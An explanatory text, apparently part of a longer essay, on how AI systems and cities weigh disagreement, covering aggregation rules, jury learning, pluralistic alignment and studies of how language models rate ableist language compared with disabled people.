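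| Group veto over the software | 0 if the objectors use it | The 70 lose something that need not have hurt anyone |
| Scope limit to simple errands | +0.42 if interpreters remain for everything else | Somebody has to enforce it |
| Deliberation | Depends on what people propose | Slow, and confident speakers may dominate |

The majority vote does worst here because it chooses a policy that makes the group worse off on average. Averaging avoids that mistake, but only because the losses are so large. If the 30 lost 2 each instead of 3, replacing the interpreters would have an average effect of +0.1, and a city that used averaging would do it. Averaging also relies on people reporting their gains and losses honestly, and anyone who knows how the city will use the figures has a reason to exaggerate.

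A veto over the software fully protects the 30 but prevents the 70 from using it. If the veto instead covered the removal of interpreters, the 70 could use the software, the 30 could keep their interpreters, and the average would be +0.7. Somebody would still have to decide who holds the veto, which raises the problem of who may represent the group.

A scope limit such as Google's low-stakes rule for SL2T gives up part of the benefit. The average of 0.42 also depends on the city continuing to pay for interpreters for everything beyond simple errands. If the city stopped paying for them, the average would fall to −0.48, lower than if it had imposed the software everywhere, because the 70 would have lost some of their gains as well.

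Deliberation has no fixed result because it can change both the options and people's preferences. Residents who met before the vote might ask for the software together with a guaranteed right to an interpreter, an option that was not on the ballot. They might also change their preferences after learning that the software handles older people's signing better than they had feared. But the guarantee would cost money, and saving money may be why the city wanted the software. The city's hearing taxpayers are not among the 100 and would have their own opinion.

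### Jury learning

AI developers often make this kind of choice without a vote when they combine the labels in their training data. For example, several people might label each online comment as abusive or acceptable, and the developer keeps the majority's answer. If 5 of 100 labellers are autistic and only those five label a comment as abusive, the software is trained to treat it as acceptable.

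In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) showed how much disagreement a majority label can hide. A standard classifier for detecting abusive comments scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.73 when the labels of people outside the majority were also counted. More training would not remove the difference, because no single answer can satisfy people who disagree.

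Their alternative is to train a model to predict how each labeller would judge a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for instance 12 people of whom six are autistic. The software draws matching labellers from the dataset, predicts their verdicts, repeats this many times and reports a middle result. It also shows who dissented and can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

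When 18 moderators of online communities composed their own juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original dataset implied. Their juries changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of jury therefore matters, but these results cannot show that the new classifications were better, because people disagree about what counts as better.

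Jury learning makes the choice of weights visible, but the developer still makes that choice. The jurors are statistical predictions of people who labelled some comments, perhaps years earlier, so their votes don't reflect any discussion of the case or any change in those people's views since. The method also gives those people no way to object to the question. For example, it can predict an autistic person's vote on whether a facial expression counts as "appropriate", but that vote doesn't cover whether software should be judging autistic people's faces at all.

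### Pluralistic alignment

Chatbots allow another option, since they can give more than one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways of doing this. The question of whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant shows how the three differ.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. The model would tell the parents about implants with and without signing, and probably about declining the operation. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and an ear surgeon and a Deaf teacher might disagree about that.

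A steerable model takes on a particular perspective when asked, such as that of a culturally Deaf adult. This could help hearing parents who have never met one. But *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can respond to such a request without representing the perspective faithfully. It might produce a caricature. Tang and colleagues also describe heated debates in deaf communities about what counts as a legitimate sign language, so there may be no single perspective to represent.

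A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 80% of that population favours an implant, about 80% of the model's answers will too. A model matched to the general public would mostly reflect hearing people's views, and one matched to signing Deaf adults might answer very differently. The figures for a small group are also uncertain. Even if the 21 Deaf people who answered Atwell and colleagues' survey had been a random sample, the true share who want sign-language technology could plausibly be between about 41% and 79%. A parent who asks once would also get a random draw from other people's opinions, which is not much help.

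More recent research has made these ideas easier to build but harder to verify. Earlier systems combined a main model with separate models for different communities to produce several perspectives, then needed another model to summarise them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to present several perspectives directly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts ordinary personalisation, in which a model adapts to one user's values, as a form of steering.

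*Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how closely models followed the decision policies of different organisations. In one field, models that differed greatly in how well they followed a policy were about equally accurate in their final answers. A clinic could therefore find that a chatbot's advice matched the clinic's policy and still not know whether the chatbot was weighing speech and signing as the clinic intended. A mismatch in that weighing might appear only in the chatbot's advice about an unusual child.

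Pluralism also works better for advice than for action. A chatbot can give a mother three views on implants, but a city has to choose whether to keep its interpreters.

### Whose judgement of ableism language models match

A model that is supposed to represent disabled people's views should at least recognise what they find offensive. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) tested this by asking language models, disabled people and non-disabled people to rate comments for ableism (prejudice against disabled people). Higher scores mean more ableism, and the last column shows how much higher each rater scored the ableist comments than the others.

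| Rater | Ableist comments | Other comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 | 4.92 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 | 3.94 |
| GPT-4 | 7.73 | 2.61 | 5.12 |
| Claude | 8.23 | 3.62 | 4.61 |
| Llama | 7.34 | 3.21 | 4.13 |
| Gemini | 5.49 | 1.78 | 3.71 |

On these averages, GPT-4 was closer to disabled people than non-disabled people were. Claude gave high scores to everything, including the harmless comments, and Gemini gave lower scores than either group of people. Similar averages do not prove agreement, since a model and a person can have the same average score while disagreeing about individual comments.

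Three commercial abuse filters did much worse. Disabled people gave the ableist comments an average toxicity score of 7.07, while the filters gave them between 3.34 and 4.03. Many of the comments contained no aggressive words. A website that relied on such a filter would leave up a lot of material that disabled readers consider harmful.

Language models also tend to miss this context. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) tested four models on ableism directed at autistic people. The models recognised language about autism but often missed harmful connotations, and their explanations tended to rely on keywords. Human labellers considered who was speaking and what effect the words might have, which matters because an autistic woman joking about herself and a stranger mocking her may use the same sentence.

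Disabled people sometimes prefer an AI's explanation to a human's, though. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) compared GPT-4o's comments on ableist language with those of trained members of the disability community. Disabled participants agreed with both equally often but significantly preferred the AI's, which they found more consistent and easier to read. They still valued the emotional depth and cultural knowledge in the human comments. A clear style can make a model's comments persuasive on subjects that the people it describes understand better.

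Flattering portrayals can also mislead. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), a study of how language models represent disability, lists distinctive words including "celebrate", "victories" and "positive vibes", as well as "frustration" and "overwhelming". A parent who read mostly about victories would learn little about the months when a child's implant is not working well.

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies and probably miss fewer insults, but greater ability does not determine whose judgement they should match. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) collected ratings from 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India, and prompted models to answer as a disabled person in India would. If the two groups disagree about a comment, a company that uses one filter in both countries has to side with one of them.
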